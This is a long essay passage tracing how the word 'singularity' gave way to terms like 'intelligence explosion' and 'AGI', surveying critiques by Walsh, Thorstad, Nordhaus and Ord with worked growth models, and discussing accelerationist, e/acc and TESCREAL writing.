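Suppose AI systems take over all of a company's research on its next AI system. Chips remain scarce and good ideas are getting harder to find, so progress is only 50 per cent faster than it was under human researchers. If the company's measure of capability used to double every year, it would have risen by a factor of 1,024 in ten years. At the new pace, it doubles fifteen times in ten years and rises by a factor of 32,768. The result is 32 times as high, but the growth is still an ordinary exponential.

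| Term | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | Yes, in the broad sense | AI systems design their successors |
| Intelligence explosion | No, if it must be rapid | Progress speeds up by half and then keeps a steady pace |
| Superintelligence | Not necessarily | The systems may be no better than good human researchers |
| AGI | Unclear | They may be able to do AI research and little else |
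| Transformative AI | Unclear | It depends on what the rest of the economy does with them |
| Technological singularity | Depends on the school | It fits Kurzweil's accelerating change, but not Good's explosion or an event horizon |

Two people who disagree about the rows marked "unclear" could make progress by finding out more, for instance by testing the company's systems on legal or medical work or by looking at economic growth. More facts would not help with the last row until they agreed on what "singularity" means. This is the best argument for Bostrom's decision, and it would hold even if the word had no embarrassing associations.

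### Signs of a shift

The evidence that people have moved to the newer terms is mostly testimony and examples, so it shows the direction of the change better than its size. AISafety.info says that people have used "singularity" inconsistently and that the AI alignment community, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, no longer uses it much. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, wrote on Twitter with regret that he was seeing the word less among people who discuss the future of humanity. He said he did not understand why, since many of them still thought an intelligence explosion was likely.

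The AI Impacts glossary has entries for intelligence explosion, superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and takeoff, but none for singularity. Most of its definitions come from Bostrom's book, so the omission probably reflects his influence more than an independent decision to avoid the word.

Recent titles fit the pattern. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses Good's term in its title and refers to superintelligence in its policy recommendations for governments and companies. Hastings-Woodhouse's article for the Future of Life Institute, *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (2025), begins by listing "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as names for machines surpassing people. She evidently expected readers to recognise "singularity", though she did not use it in her title.

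Most of these examples come from people who work on the risks of AI, many of whom know one another. They are evidence that this community changed its vocabulary, but not of what philosophers, economists or the public did. Bostrom did not start the change. The Singularity Institute was looking for a new name in 2012, and the questionnaire that avoided the word went out that November. His book gave people a published reason, from an Oxford philosopher, for avoiding the word, which several of them were already doing.

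### The same complaints about the new terms

Ten years after Bostrom's book, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made almost the same two complaints about AGI. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* calls it an imprecise term that has gathered "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and available in millions of copies. He uses "the Singularity" for a view he rejects, that such systems would transform the world within seconds or days.

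Critics of the AI industry go further. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, companies such as OpenAI revived "AGI" in the 2010s as shorthand for machines that would rival and then surpass people, and later made the term central to their marketing. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call it a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that its definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it, and they quote Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, admitting that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Glassner (2026), in *Tech Words Mean Anything (and Nothing)*, says that when he hears "AGI" outside a technical paper, he mentally replaces it with "bopperousness".

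Hanna and Bender are right about the definitions, as the disagreement over Astra shows. Their claim that AGI did not refer to any particular imminent technology is less convincing now, because by the end of the following year AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics. AGI can be a vague and promotional term even while the technology it loosely describes improves quickly.

Sixteen researchers, several of them at Google and at the AI company Hugging Face, make the most careful version of the criticism. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared term hides the fact that people want different things. They list eight meanings of "generality" alone, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle and its performance on unfamiliar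 material. An experimenter trying to show progress towards AGI may never have to say what result would count as failure.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that disputes over a term can be useful. Arguments about what "privacy" and "fairness" mean, for example, can bring conflicting values into the open. They say that similar disputes affect "superintelligence" and "human-level AI", so a better synonym would not satisfy them. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals and say what each one is for, which takes Bostrom's demand for precision further than he did.

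In 2026, critics attacked "superintelligence" for its associations. At the United Nations in September, Donald Trump proposed that people say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and said that whoever wins it wins. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that such language misdirects public concern and the law. The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026) treats the new name as a branding exercise that distracts people from AI's human problems. Trump's usage would also erase Bostrom's distinction, because if all AI is called superintelligence, people need another word for an intellect that greatly exceeds their own.

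Sinha traces part of the trouble to the word "intelligence". John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" for a funding proposal in 1955, largely to set his project apart from the rival field of cybernetics, and people have measured machines against human minds ever since. His colleague Marvin Minsky later called "intelligence" a suitcase word, because people pack so many different abilities into it. Most of the terms that replaced "singularity" include the word "intelligence" and so share its ambiguity.

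Some people who take the danger of AI seriously dislike all of these terms. *Language and My Frustration Continue in Our RSI*, a post addressed to people who fear that AI will kill everyone, rejects "singularity", "AGI" and "intelligence explosion", and criticizes "recursive self improvement" for sounding like a self-help book. The post accepts "intelligence explosion" as a reasonable idea but argues for dropping the term because people find it silly and do not engage with the reasoning behind it. It recommends "sudden capabilities increase", and "value lock-in" for the point after which nobody can change the values that determine the long-term future. It also expresses doubt that anyone will follow this advice.

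The success of AGI suggests that "singularity" was damaged more by its associations than by its ambiguity, the two faults Bostrom found in it. In 2012 he and Müller thought both terms too partisan for a questionnaire. AGI has remained about as hard to define as it was then, yet it spread through the industry, and OpenAI's charter is built around it. If ambiguity were enough to drive a word out of use, AGI should have disappeared too. AGI seems to have fared better because well-funded laboratories took it up, while most people still connected "singularity" with Kurzweil and with a company that sells courses to executives. Ambiguity may have played some part, since arguments about AGI all concern what a system can do, whereas people who argue about the singularity may not agree on whether it is a process, a date or a limit to prediction.

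None of the new terms quite replaces "singularity." When someone suggested "intelligence explosion" to Ladish, he answered that it sounded like a process and that he wanted to refer to the outcome. "Superintelligence" refers to what would exist by then, and "takeoff" refers to the transition, but neither refers to the moment when history changes or to the time that follows. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which removed "singularity" from its own name in 2013, replied that he still uses the word for the event and "post-singularity" for the period after it.

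## Philosophers and economists who still use the word

Most of the people who replaced "singularity" with newer terms work on the risks of AI, but other scholars still use the word. Since 2012 it has appeared in the titles of academic books, a special issue of the journal *Information*, and articles on AI and economics. This suggests that it still has some academic standing. However, many of these scholars doubt that a singularity is coming, so it also matters what they use the word for.

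### A book of hypotheses with replies

Eden, a computer scientist, recalls that by 2009 he and his colleagues could not judge the critics' objections because it was unclear which arguments the critics were attacking. So they ran sessions at European conferences on computing and philosophy in Barcelona and Munich, then invited nearly everyone who had studied the subject to write for the volume *Singularity Hypotheses*.

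Springer published the book in April 2013, with twenty chapters and one part for sceptics. The editors printed short replies after most of the essays. *The Singularity Hypothesis*, a web page by the co-editor Eric Steinhart, lists 21 replies to 17 of the 19 essays that follow the introduction. Advocates and sceptics answered each other. Hanson replied to an essay on the intelligence explosion, and both Kurzweil and Vinge replied to Modis's "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen".

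*Singularity Hypotheses* came out less than three months after the Singularity Institute renamed itself MIRI. In *“Singularity Hypotheses” Published* (2013), MIRI reported that its researchers and associates had written four of the book's twenty chapters. They were still willing to publish under the word "singularity" after their organization had dropped it from its name.

On Springer's page for *Singularity Hypotheses*, Hutter welcomes the singularity as "finally" a "socially, philosophically, and scientifically acceptable topic". David Wood, who chaired the group London Futurists, thought a rigorous new field, "Singularity Studies", might be about to emerge. Publishers print such comments to sell books, and Hutter's "finally" implies that the topic had not been acceptable before. The book also belongs to a series for scientifically literate non-specialists, so it is weaker evidence of the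 topic's academic standing than a specialist journal would be.

In his 2016 report, Eden concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of the century share three features:

- acceleration, in which some quantity such as intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output grows ever faster;
- discontinuity, a turning point in history past which people cannot foresee events;
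- superintelligence, meaning minds so capable that IQ scores no longer tell us anything about them.

The list helps critics specify which parts they reject. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity. He sees no reason why the arrival of superintelligence should matter more on a cosmic scale than earlier increases in complexity.

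Eden's formula unifies accounts of the singularity less than it seems to, because he could always dismiss as careless any account that lacked one of its features. Kurzweil, for instance, agreed that the singularity was not a discrete event. Eden also blamed much of the confusion in the debate on people using one word for both dangerous AI and human enhancement.

In the introduction to *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues also set out an argument that many advocates rely on. They argue that technological progress has long been accelerating, and that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades. Later critics focused on the second claim.

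### Walsh's six objections

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, defined the singularity as the point at which people build a machine that can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would grow exponentially.

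Walsh noted that people outside mainstream AI research discussed the singularity more than those within it. He thought this might be partly because advocates were often outsiders. He regretted that the idea had become associated with life extension and transhumanism, because this distracted people from the question of whether machines will be able to improve their own intelligence exponentially fast, which he considered important.

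| Walsh's name for the objection | His reasoning | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-thinking dog | A dog that thought faster would still not play chess | Speed is worth more to a mind that can already do research |
| Anthropocentric | Nothing makes human intelligence a special tipping point | The tipping point may be the ability to do AI research, wherever that lies |
| Meta-intelligence | Doing a task well differs from improving one's ability to learn it | Improving learning algorithms is also a task, and machines may learn it |
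| Diminishing returns | If each gain is half the one before, intelligence may never more than double | Nobody has shown that gains must shrink so fast |
| Limits of intelligence | Physical laws, or limits that emerge from complexity, may set a ceiling | The ceiling may be far above the human level |
| Computational complexity | Even exponential improvement cannot overcome the hardest problems | People face the same difficulty |

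The last objection applies, for example, to a problem that takes twice as long to solve for each item added to it. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. Walsh granted that programs often find good approximate answers to such problems, but he thought this had limits too.

He considered the meta-intelligence objection one of the strongest. In 2016 he pointed out that better speech and image recognition had not improved deep learning itself, and that people had worked hard for every advance in the algorithms. AI systems have since started to do some of this work, so his example is out of date, but it is still unclear whether they can do all of it.

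Walsh also made two mathematical "quibbles". The first was that exponential growth never reaches a mathematical singularity. The second was that the same progress may be exponential on one scale of intelligence and linear on another, since the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line.

### Thorstad's argument about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosopher David Thorstad concentrated on how fast machines could improve. He took his definition from the Eden volume, where a singularity hypothesis is the claim that a particular quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad chose the version in which the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines.

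He granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He then asked how much further they would have to go. Advocates usually mean a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Even if it doubled every two years, that increase would take twenty years. Most advocates therefore assume faster-than-exponential growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

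Such growth also has to last. Thorstad's warning is a 1960 model of world population, which fitted past growth well and implied an infinite population by 2026. The actual figure for 2026 is a little over eight billion. He gives five reasons to expect machine intelligence to slow down too, or at least to demand strong evidence that it won't:

- A claim this extraordinary starts out improbable, so it needs unusually good evidence.
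- Good ideas get harder to find. Drug companies obtained more than forty approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If engineers speed up nine tenths of an algorithm and cannot speed up the rest, it becomes at most ten times faster.
- Growth uses up resources and runs into physical laws. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
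- Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and several other tasks.

The strength of the first reason depends on how much the advocate claims. A thousandfold rise in general intelligence is extraordinary, but a million copies of a machine slightly better than the best scientists would be a much smaller step and could still change the world. Thorstad says that some weaker economic hypotheses deserve serious consideration, so his paper's title sounds broader than the hypothesis he argues against.

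The bottleneck argument also allows for a great deal of change. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord considers a case in which AI makes AI research ten times faster but doesn't otherwise change the shape of the curve. People would then face a decade's worth of progress every year, which Ord thinks could be dangerous. Thorstad's example allows the same tenfold speed-up.

The last reason depends on the choice of scale, and neither side has a scale that settles the question. Chess players' Elo ratings are logarithms of their strength, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 means about 100 to 1. A program that gains points at a steady rate therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially, and Ord remarks that it is unclear whether linear or exponential growth is the better description. Thorstad invited advocates to propose a measure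 that does grow exponentially. One candidate is the length of the computer tasks that AI systems can complete, which the evaluator METR tracks. But Ord warns that this measure could go to infinity once a system did the benchmark's tasks without error, even if it still lacked creativity or learned slowly.

Thorstad then argues that the leading philosophers have not met his demand for evidence. Chalmers had supported his claim about ever better designers by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but worse at designing computers.

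Bostrom's argument is more mathematical. He sets the rate at which intelligence improves equal to the effort devoted to improving it, divided by the difficulty of further improvement. If a machine's effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*, and the difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. To get faster growth, Bostrom supposes that the difficulty falls in proportion to 1/*I*, which makes the rate proportional to *I*². He defends this partly by supposing that roughly constant effort has doubled the capacity of computers every eighteen months. Thorstad answers that the effort was nowhere near constant. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending far more.

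If Thorstad is right, a single machine is less likely to gain control of the world before rivals and governments can respond. He praises writers who argue that AI is dangerous without assuming a singularity, but thinks they must work harder to show that slower, weaker systems could destroy humanity.

### When growth becomes singular

The second of Thorstad's reasons, that ideas get harder to find, is easiest to assess with an equation. Suppose that a level of technology, *A*, grows according to

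d*A*/d*t* = *aA*^(1+φ),

where *a* is a positive constant and the growth rate is *aA*^φ. This is the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kAʳ* from models of recursive self-improvement, with 1 + φ in place of *r*. Growth is therefore exponential if φ = 0 and singular, reaching infinity at a finite date, if φ is positive. For positive φ, the solution is

*A*(*t*) = (*A*₀^(−φ) − φ*at*)^(−1/φ),

where *A*₀ is the starting level. The bracket shrinks to zero, and *A* goes to infinity, at *t* = 1/(φ*aA*₀^φ).

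Let *A*₀ = 1 and *a* = 0.02, so that growth starts at 2 per cent a year, and compare φ = 0 with φ = 1.

| Year | *A* if φ = 0 | *A* if φ = 1 | Annual growth rate if φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 2.46 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.72 | Infinite | Infinite |

The two curves are fairly close for the first 25 years. By year 45, technology has improved tenfold on one curve and about 2.5-fold on the other. At year 50, the faster curve has no finite value.

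Any positive φ eventually leads to infinity, but the date may be remote. If φ were 0.1, the singularity would come in year 500. In year 50, *A* would be 2.87, compared with 2.72 for the exponential, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. Calling growth "singular" is a definite claim, but decades of data may not be enough to test it.

In models where *A* is the efficiency of AI researchers, φ = λ − β. Here λ measures how much extra researchers add to progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, for example, φ is 0.3 and growth is singular, even though each idea is harder to find than the last. Thorstad's evidence about drugs and semiconductors shows that β is above zero. To rule out singular growth in these models, he would have to show that β is at least as large as λ.

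The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two kinds of growth explosion in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017). In one, the growth rate rises without limit but output always stays finite. In the other, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the table. They also discussed what might prevent either kind, and Thorstad took his point about bottlenecks from them.

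### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist Nordhaus (2017) defined the singularity by a measurable threshold, the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. In the table above, growth passes that rate in year 45, five years before the mathematical singularity. Nordhaus (2021) published a later version in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*.

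Nordhaus points out that an economy needs more than computing. Consumers need physical goods such as food, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. Cheaper computing can therefore transform the whole economy only if it replaces these other inputs. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, firms respond to cheaper computing by buying so much more that computing takes a growing share of their costs, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, computing's share shrinks, and the slowest-growing inputs eventually limit the economy. At exactly 1, the shares stay the same and growth is steady.

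Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25, and information technology that becomes 10 per cent more productive every year. Little seems to happen for decades, but after about 70 years growth becomes extremely fast. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, points out that the economy accelerates although the rate of innovation never changes. Output follows roughly a double exponential, so it is finite on every date and belongs to the first of the two kinds of growth explosion. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, but their wages grow by 200 per cent a year in year 80.

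Nordhaus then checked whether the United States showed signs of approaching this.

| Indicator | Expected before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Near 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of national income | Rising | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
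| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly | Negative |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rising | Rising | Positive |
| Unmeasured progress showing up in other industries | Rapid productivity growth there | No broad sign of it | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital receives 80 per cent of income. If the recent trend continues, that would happen around 2100, give or take twenty years. The other positive indicator would take more than a century to reach the same level. Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near". *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the 2021 version, reports the same conclusion, that it will not come before 2100.

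These tests are much better than an argument from computing speed alone, but the data in the 2017 version stop around 2015, before the spread of large language models. The dates also come from extending slow trends in a straight line, although growth is supposed to accelerate under the theory. Nordhaus deliberately modelled machines that replace labour in production, not machines that speed up research. An intelligence explosion could start inside a few laboratories without moving any of the six indicators. His point about substitution would still apply afterwards, because even very intelligent machines cannot make the economy explode if scarce labour or materials limit production.

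Nordhaus gave physical limits less weight than Thorstad did. He thought efficiency might keep pace with growth for a long time, because the energy needed for one calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a 1940s computer.

### The time each improvement takes

The equation for d*A*/d*t* treats progress as continuous, so it leaves out the generation time, which must shrink rapidly towards zero for growth to be singular. Ord works out how rapidly it must shrink in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which Forethought published in August 2026.

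If improvements arrive only once a year, the singularity disappears, but the result is almost as dramatic. In the case where *A* would otherwise reach infinity in year 50, it is about 18 in that year and about 575 in year 55. It passes a million in year 57 and remains finite on every later date.

Even a generation time that shrinks towards zero may not be enough for a singularity. If successive improvements take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first million take about 14 years, but the total time grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many have happened. If they take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, all of them fit into about 1.64 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* contains a proof that growth is singular only if the times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. When the total time is finite, the gains can be tiny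 and even shrinking, as long as their sum has no limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time can fall to zero. A new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades, and a better training method can take months. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, but he doubts this could achieve much without changes to the model itself. He finds it plausible that AI research would speed up from a human pace to a much faster but steady exponential, and later level off.

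His result also implies that a singularity is harder to detect. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10, 20 and 30 per cent in three successive months. This growth is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continues, the curve never reaches infinity. A finite run of measurements cannot show whether a singularity lies ahead unless one already knows the form of the equation.

Even a real infinity in the data may mean little if it comes only from the way something is measured. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable, this time goes to infinity, while the percentage of correct answers reaches 100.

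### Definitions and critics

Thorstad, Nordhaus and Ord disagree about much, but each makes clear what would count as a singularity. Thorstad uses the word for a three-part hypothesis, Nordhaus sets a growth rate, and Ord requires a curve that goes to infinity. The word seems to cause little trouble when an author defines it this specifically.

The word is also common among people who reject the idea. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, three of the six essays in the sceptics' part have a form of the word in their titles, compared with two of the thirteen essays in the other parts. Three of those thirteen use "intelligence explosion" or "biointelligence explosion" instead. These numbers are small, but the difference is probably because critics need a name that readers already connect with the view under attack, while advocates can choose whatever name suits their argument.

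The word is less established in economics than Nordhaus's title suggests. He found "remarkably little writing on Singularity" in modern macroeconomics, although his colleagues had written much more about robots. He warned them that his account of the idea would resemble science fiction.

Academic publication doesn't guarantee a precise meaning either. Logan and Braga's *AI and the Singularity* (2020) collects papers from the special issue of *Information*, including "The Singularity May Be Near" by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Logan and Braga invited contributors to support or criticize their lead paper, which rejected the singularity. But they defined the singularity only as the notion that computers can exceed human intelligence, which leaves out acceleration and discontinuity. Walsh would count as a believer under this definition, because he expected machines to do so within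 a few decades.

Logan and Braga argued that machines lack curiosity, intuition, humour and many other parts of human intelligence. They also described how an automated program missed a signal from two merging neutron stars, which a scientist found by checking the data himself. From this they concluded that AI "will never entirely replace human intelligence". The story shows that people should check such programs, but it has no bearing on whether machines could design better machines, or how fast.

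## The word in techno-optimist and accelerationist writing

Scholars who write about the singularity mostly argue about whether it will happen. In political writing, using the word also suggests which side a person is on. Critics of the technology industry connect it with techno-optimism, the view that technical progress is the main source of human good and that people should speed it up. The connection took about thirty years to form. Accelerationists, who want to deliberately speed up technological or economic change, contributed less to it than one might expect. Their two best-known texts from the 2020s use "singularity" only once between them.

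### The Extropians and perpetual progress

The Extropians started the organised transhumanist movement in the late 1980s. They took their name from "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy, or disorder. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the philosopher Émile Torres lists the values they passed on to later groups, including "perpetual progress" and "self-transformation".

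Someone can believe in perpetual progress without expecting a singularity. Progress can continue forever without a break in history, and the Extropian Max More had expected only a surge. Another Extropian coined "singularitarian", but even that word at first implied no politics, because it covered people who dreaded a singularity as well as people who welcomed it.

Later writers reserved the word for people with more commitment. Yudkowsky used it for activists, and in his 2000 plan he gave them a political cause, resisting AI regulation. In 2005, Kurzweil used it for anyone who understood the singularity and had thought about what it meant for their own life.

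### Nick Land's technocapital singularity

The British philosopher Nick Land gave the word a different meaning in his 1994 talk "Meltdown". He began, "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity", and traced the capture to the Renaissance and the first ocean voyages. According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a reposted magazine profile, few people in the audience had any idea what he was talking about.

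Land's singularity had therefore been under way for centuries, whereas Vinge, writing a year earlier, had placed his in the near future. For Land, the runaway process was the economy, and intelligent machines were one of its products. Epoch Magazine explains that he came to treat trade, empire and law as surface effects of a process in which markets and machines keep amplifying each other, so that capitalism works like an inhuman circuit that nobody directs. This is more an interpretation of history than a forecast, and Land gives no date or measurement that could prove it wrong.

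Land asks little of his readers. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he compares the situation to brake failure and says that any public conversation about acceleration is starting "just in time to be too late". In his more political writing, however, he accused universities, the media and other progressive institutions of obstructing "acceleration into techno-commercial Singularity", according to d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. Land and the blogger Curtis Yarvin attacked these institutions, which they called "the Cathedral". Both men despised egalitarianism, and people now call their movement neoreaction or the Dark Enlightenment.

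Land's use of "singularity" is the first clear case of the word marking a political side. Kurzweil's readers could look forward to long lives and better bodies, but Land promised ordinary people nothing and gave them no role except as spectators.

### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, which is sympathetic to the new movement, reports that many people replied by asking what e/acc was. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) answered them in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their argument has four steps:

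- Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy from their surroundings and turn it into entropy, which is how life arose.
- Intelligence helps living things find energy, and capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, because it directs resources to whatever is useful to civilisation.
- By a theorem of the biologist R. A. Fisher, a population's average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. Regulation reduces variety, so it slows adaptation.
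- People should therefore let markets experiment freely and speed the process towards its "asymptotic limit", the technocapital singularity.

Beff Jezos and bayeslord credit Land in a footnote for the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and they do not mention Kurzweil. The phrase "asymptotic limit" could mean that the curve goes to infinity at a finite date or, conversely, that it levels off like an S-curve. The notes give no equation to clarify which they expect.

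The third step also has a gap, because fitness in Fisher's theorem means success at reproducing, and a dangerous virus can be very fit in this sense. Free competition may well select what spreads fastest, but this does not show the result is good for anyone.

The argument's last step infers what people should do from what the universe favours. A reader commenting below the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. This is a good objection, since knowing from physics what is likely to happen doesn't settle what people should want.

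Beff Jezos and bayeslord also drop Kurzweil's promise that people would remain human. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and they think intelligence must move into other materials to reach the stars. They ask people to work directly on that move and to leave new technologies to the market.

In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes another e/acc text's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". If so, regulators can do it little harm, and it has little need for a movement to defend it. In 1998, Vinge had noted how persuasive people find an outcome presented as both good and inevitable.

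### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and later a large venture capital firm, brought these ideas to a much bigger audience. He already had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle, as 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* points out. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, that everything good depends on growth, and that free markets produce technology best. He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, but insists that the machine "works for us", whereas Land describes it as under nobody's control.

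The manifesto does not contain the word "singularity", but Andreessen quotes Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and defines accelerationism as the deliberate effort to make sure the law comes true. This turns Kurzweil's forecast into a duty, which is odd because people can fail to carry out a duty, and Kurzweil thought that nobody could stop progress.

Andreessen also expects an "intelligence takeoff" and wants to put intelligence and energy into a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". A feedback loop does not necessarily reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose both start at 1 and grow continuously, each at a yearly rate of 5 per cent of the other's level. Both then grow exponentially and reach about 2.7 in year 20. If the yearly rate is instead 5 per cent of the two levels multiplied together, both become infinite in year 20. Andreessen presumably meant "infinity" as a figure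 of speech, because he writes elsewhere that change "only happens on the margin", which is hard to reconcile with a break in history.

| | Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022 | Andreessen, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Singularity" | Once, as "technocapital singularity" | Never |
| Kurzweil | Not mentioned | Quoted, with his law |
| Land | Credited in a footnote | Credited for "techno-capital machine" |
| Who should benefit | Intelligence, in any material | People, 50 billion of them or more |
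| Opponents | Central planners and people in effective altruism who oppose AGI | Ideas such as "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" |
| What readers should do | Leave technology to the market and help minds move beyond biology | Build things, expand energy use enormously and resist any slowing of AI |

Andreessen's manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" whose work, he says, will turn readers into techno-optimists. The list includes Kurzweil, Land, Beff Jezos, bayeslord and von Neumann, as well as two critics of the singularity, Kevin Kelly and William Nordhaus. Good and Vinge are not on it.

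Fortune (2023) described Andreessen's vision as attractive but found it amusing that a Silicon Valley investor would accuse unelected experts of "playing God with everyone else's lives". Andreessen had written that if people block AI that could have saved lives, the resulting deaths are "a form of murder". This treats everyone who urges caution as an enemy, including many of those who used the word "singularity" before him.

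### The TESCREAL paper

Critics, meanwhile, were giving the word their own political meaning. In 2023, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru began using the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies they blamed for the race to build AGI. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, the acronym was in circulation well before their paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

| Ideology | Central belief or aim |
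|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to exceed their biological limits |
| Extropianism | Progress has no end, and posthuman minds should spread into space |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman intelligence is coming and will transform the world |
| Cosmism | People will merge with technology and achieve much of what religions promise |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better |
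| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

Gebru and Torres studied writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on money and organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes the lineage they draw. A first wave of eugenicists, starting with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. A second wave arose in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make improvement possible within one generation. Transhumanism links the two waves because twentieth-century eugenicists developed it. Torres's main example is Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to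 1962.

Gebru and Torres also argue that the old attitudes survive, and point to the movement's preoccupation with IQ. In the Truthdig essay, Torres cites a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list. Bostrom later apologised for a slur in it, but Torres complains that he did not withdraw its claim about race and intelligence. Torres also cites a passage where Bostrom's list of threats to humanity's future includes the possibility that less intellectually gifted people will have more children.

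This evidence shows that some prominent transhumanists had ties to eugenics or shared some of its concerns, but not that the idea of a singularity came from eugenics. Good argued from the ability of machines to design machines, and his reasoning doesn't involve heredity. Vinge did list biological improvement of the brain as one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, but he expected computers to matter more. Eugenics and singularitarianism are linked mostly by people who held both sets of beliefs.

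Jaiswal reports Gebru and Torres's estimate that present and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the seven ideologies. They name Musk, Thiel, Altman, Andreessen, Tallinn and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. Thiel and Tallinn had both donated to the Singularity Institute. The people and funding do overlap, but a single total doesn't show what the money was for. Tallinn, for example, invested early in DeepMind, which set out to build AGI, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

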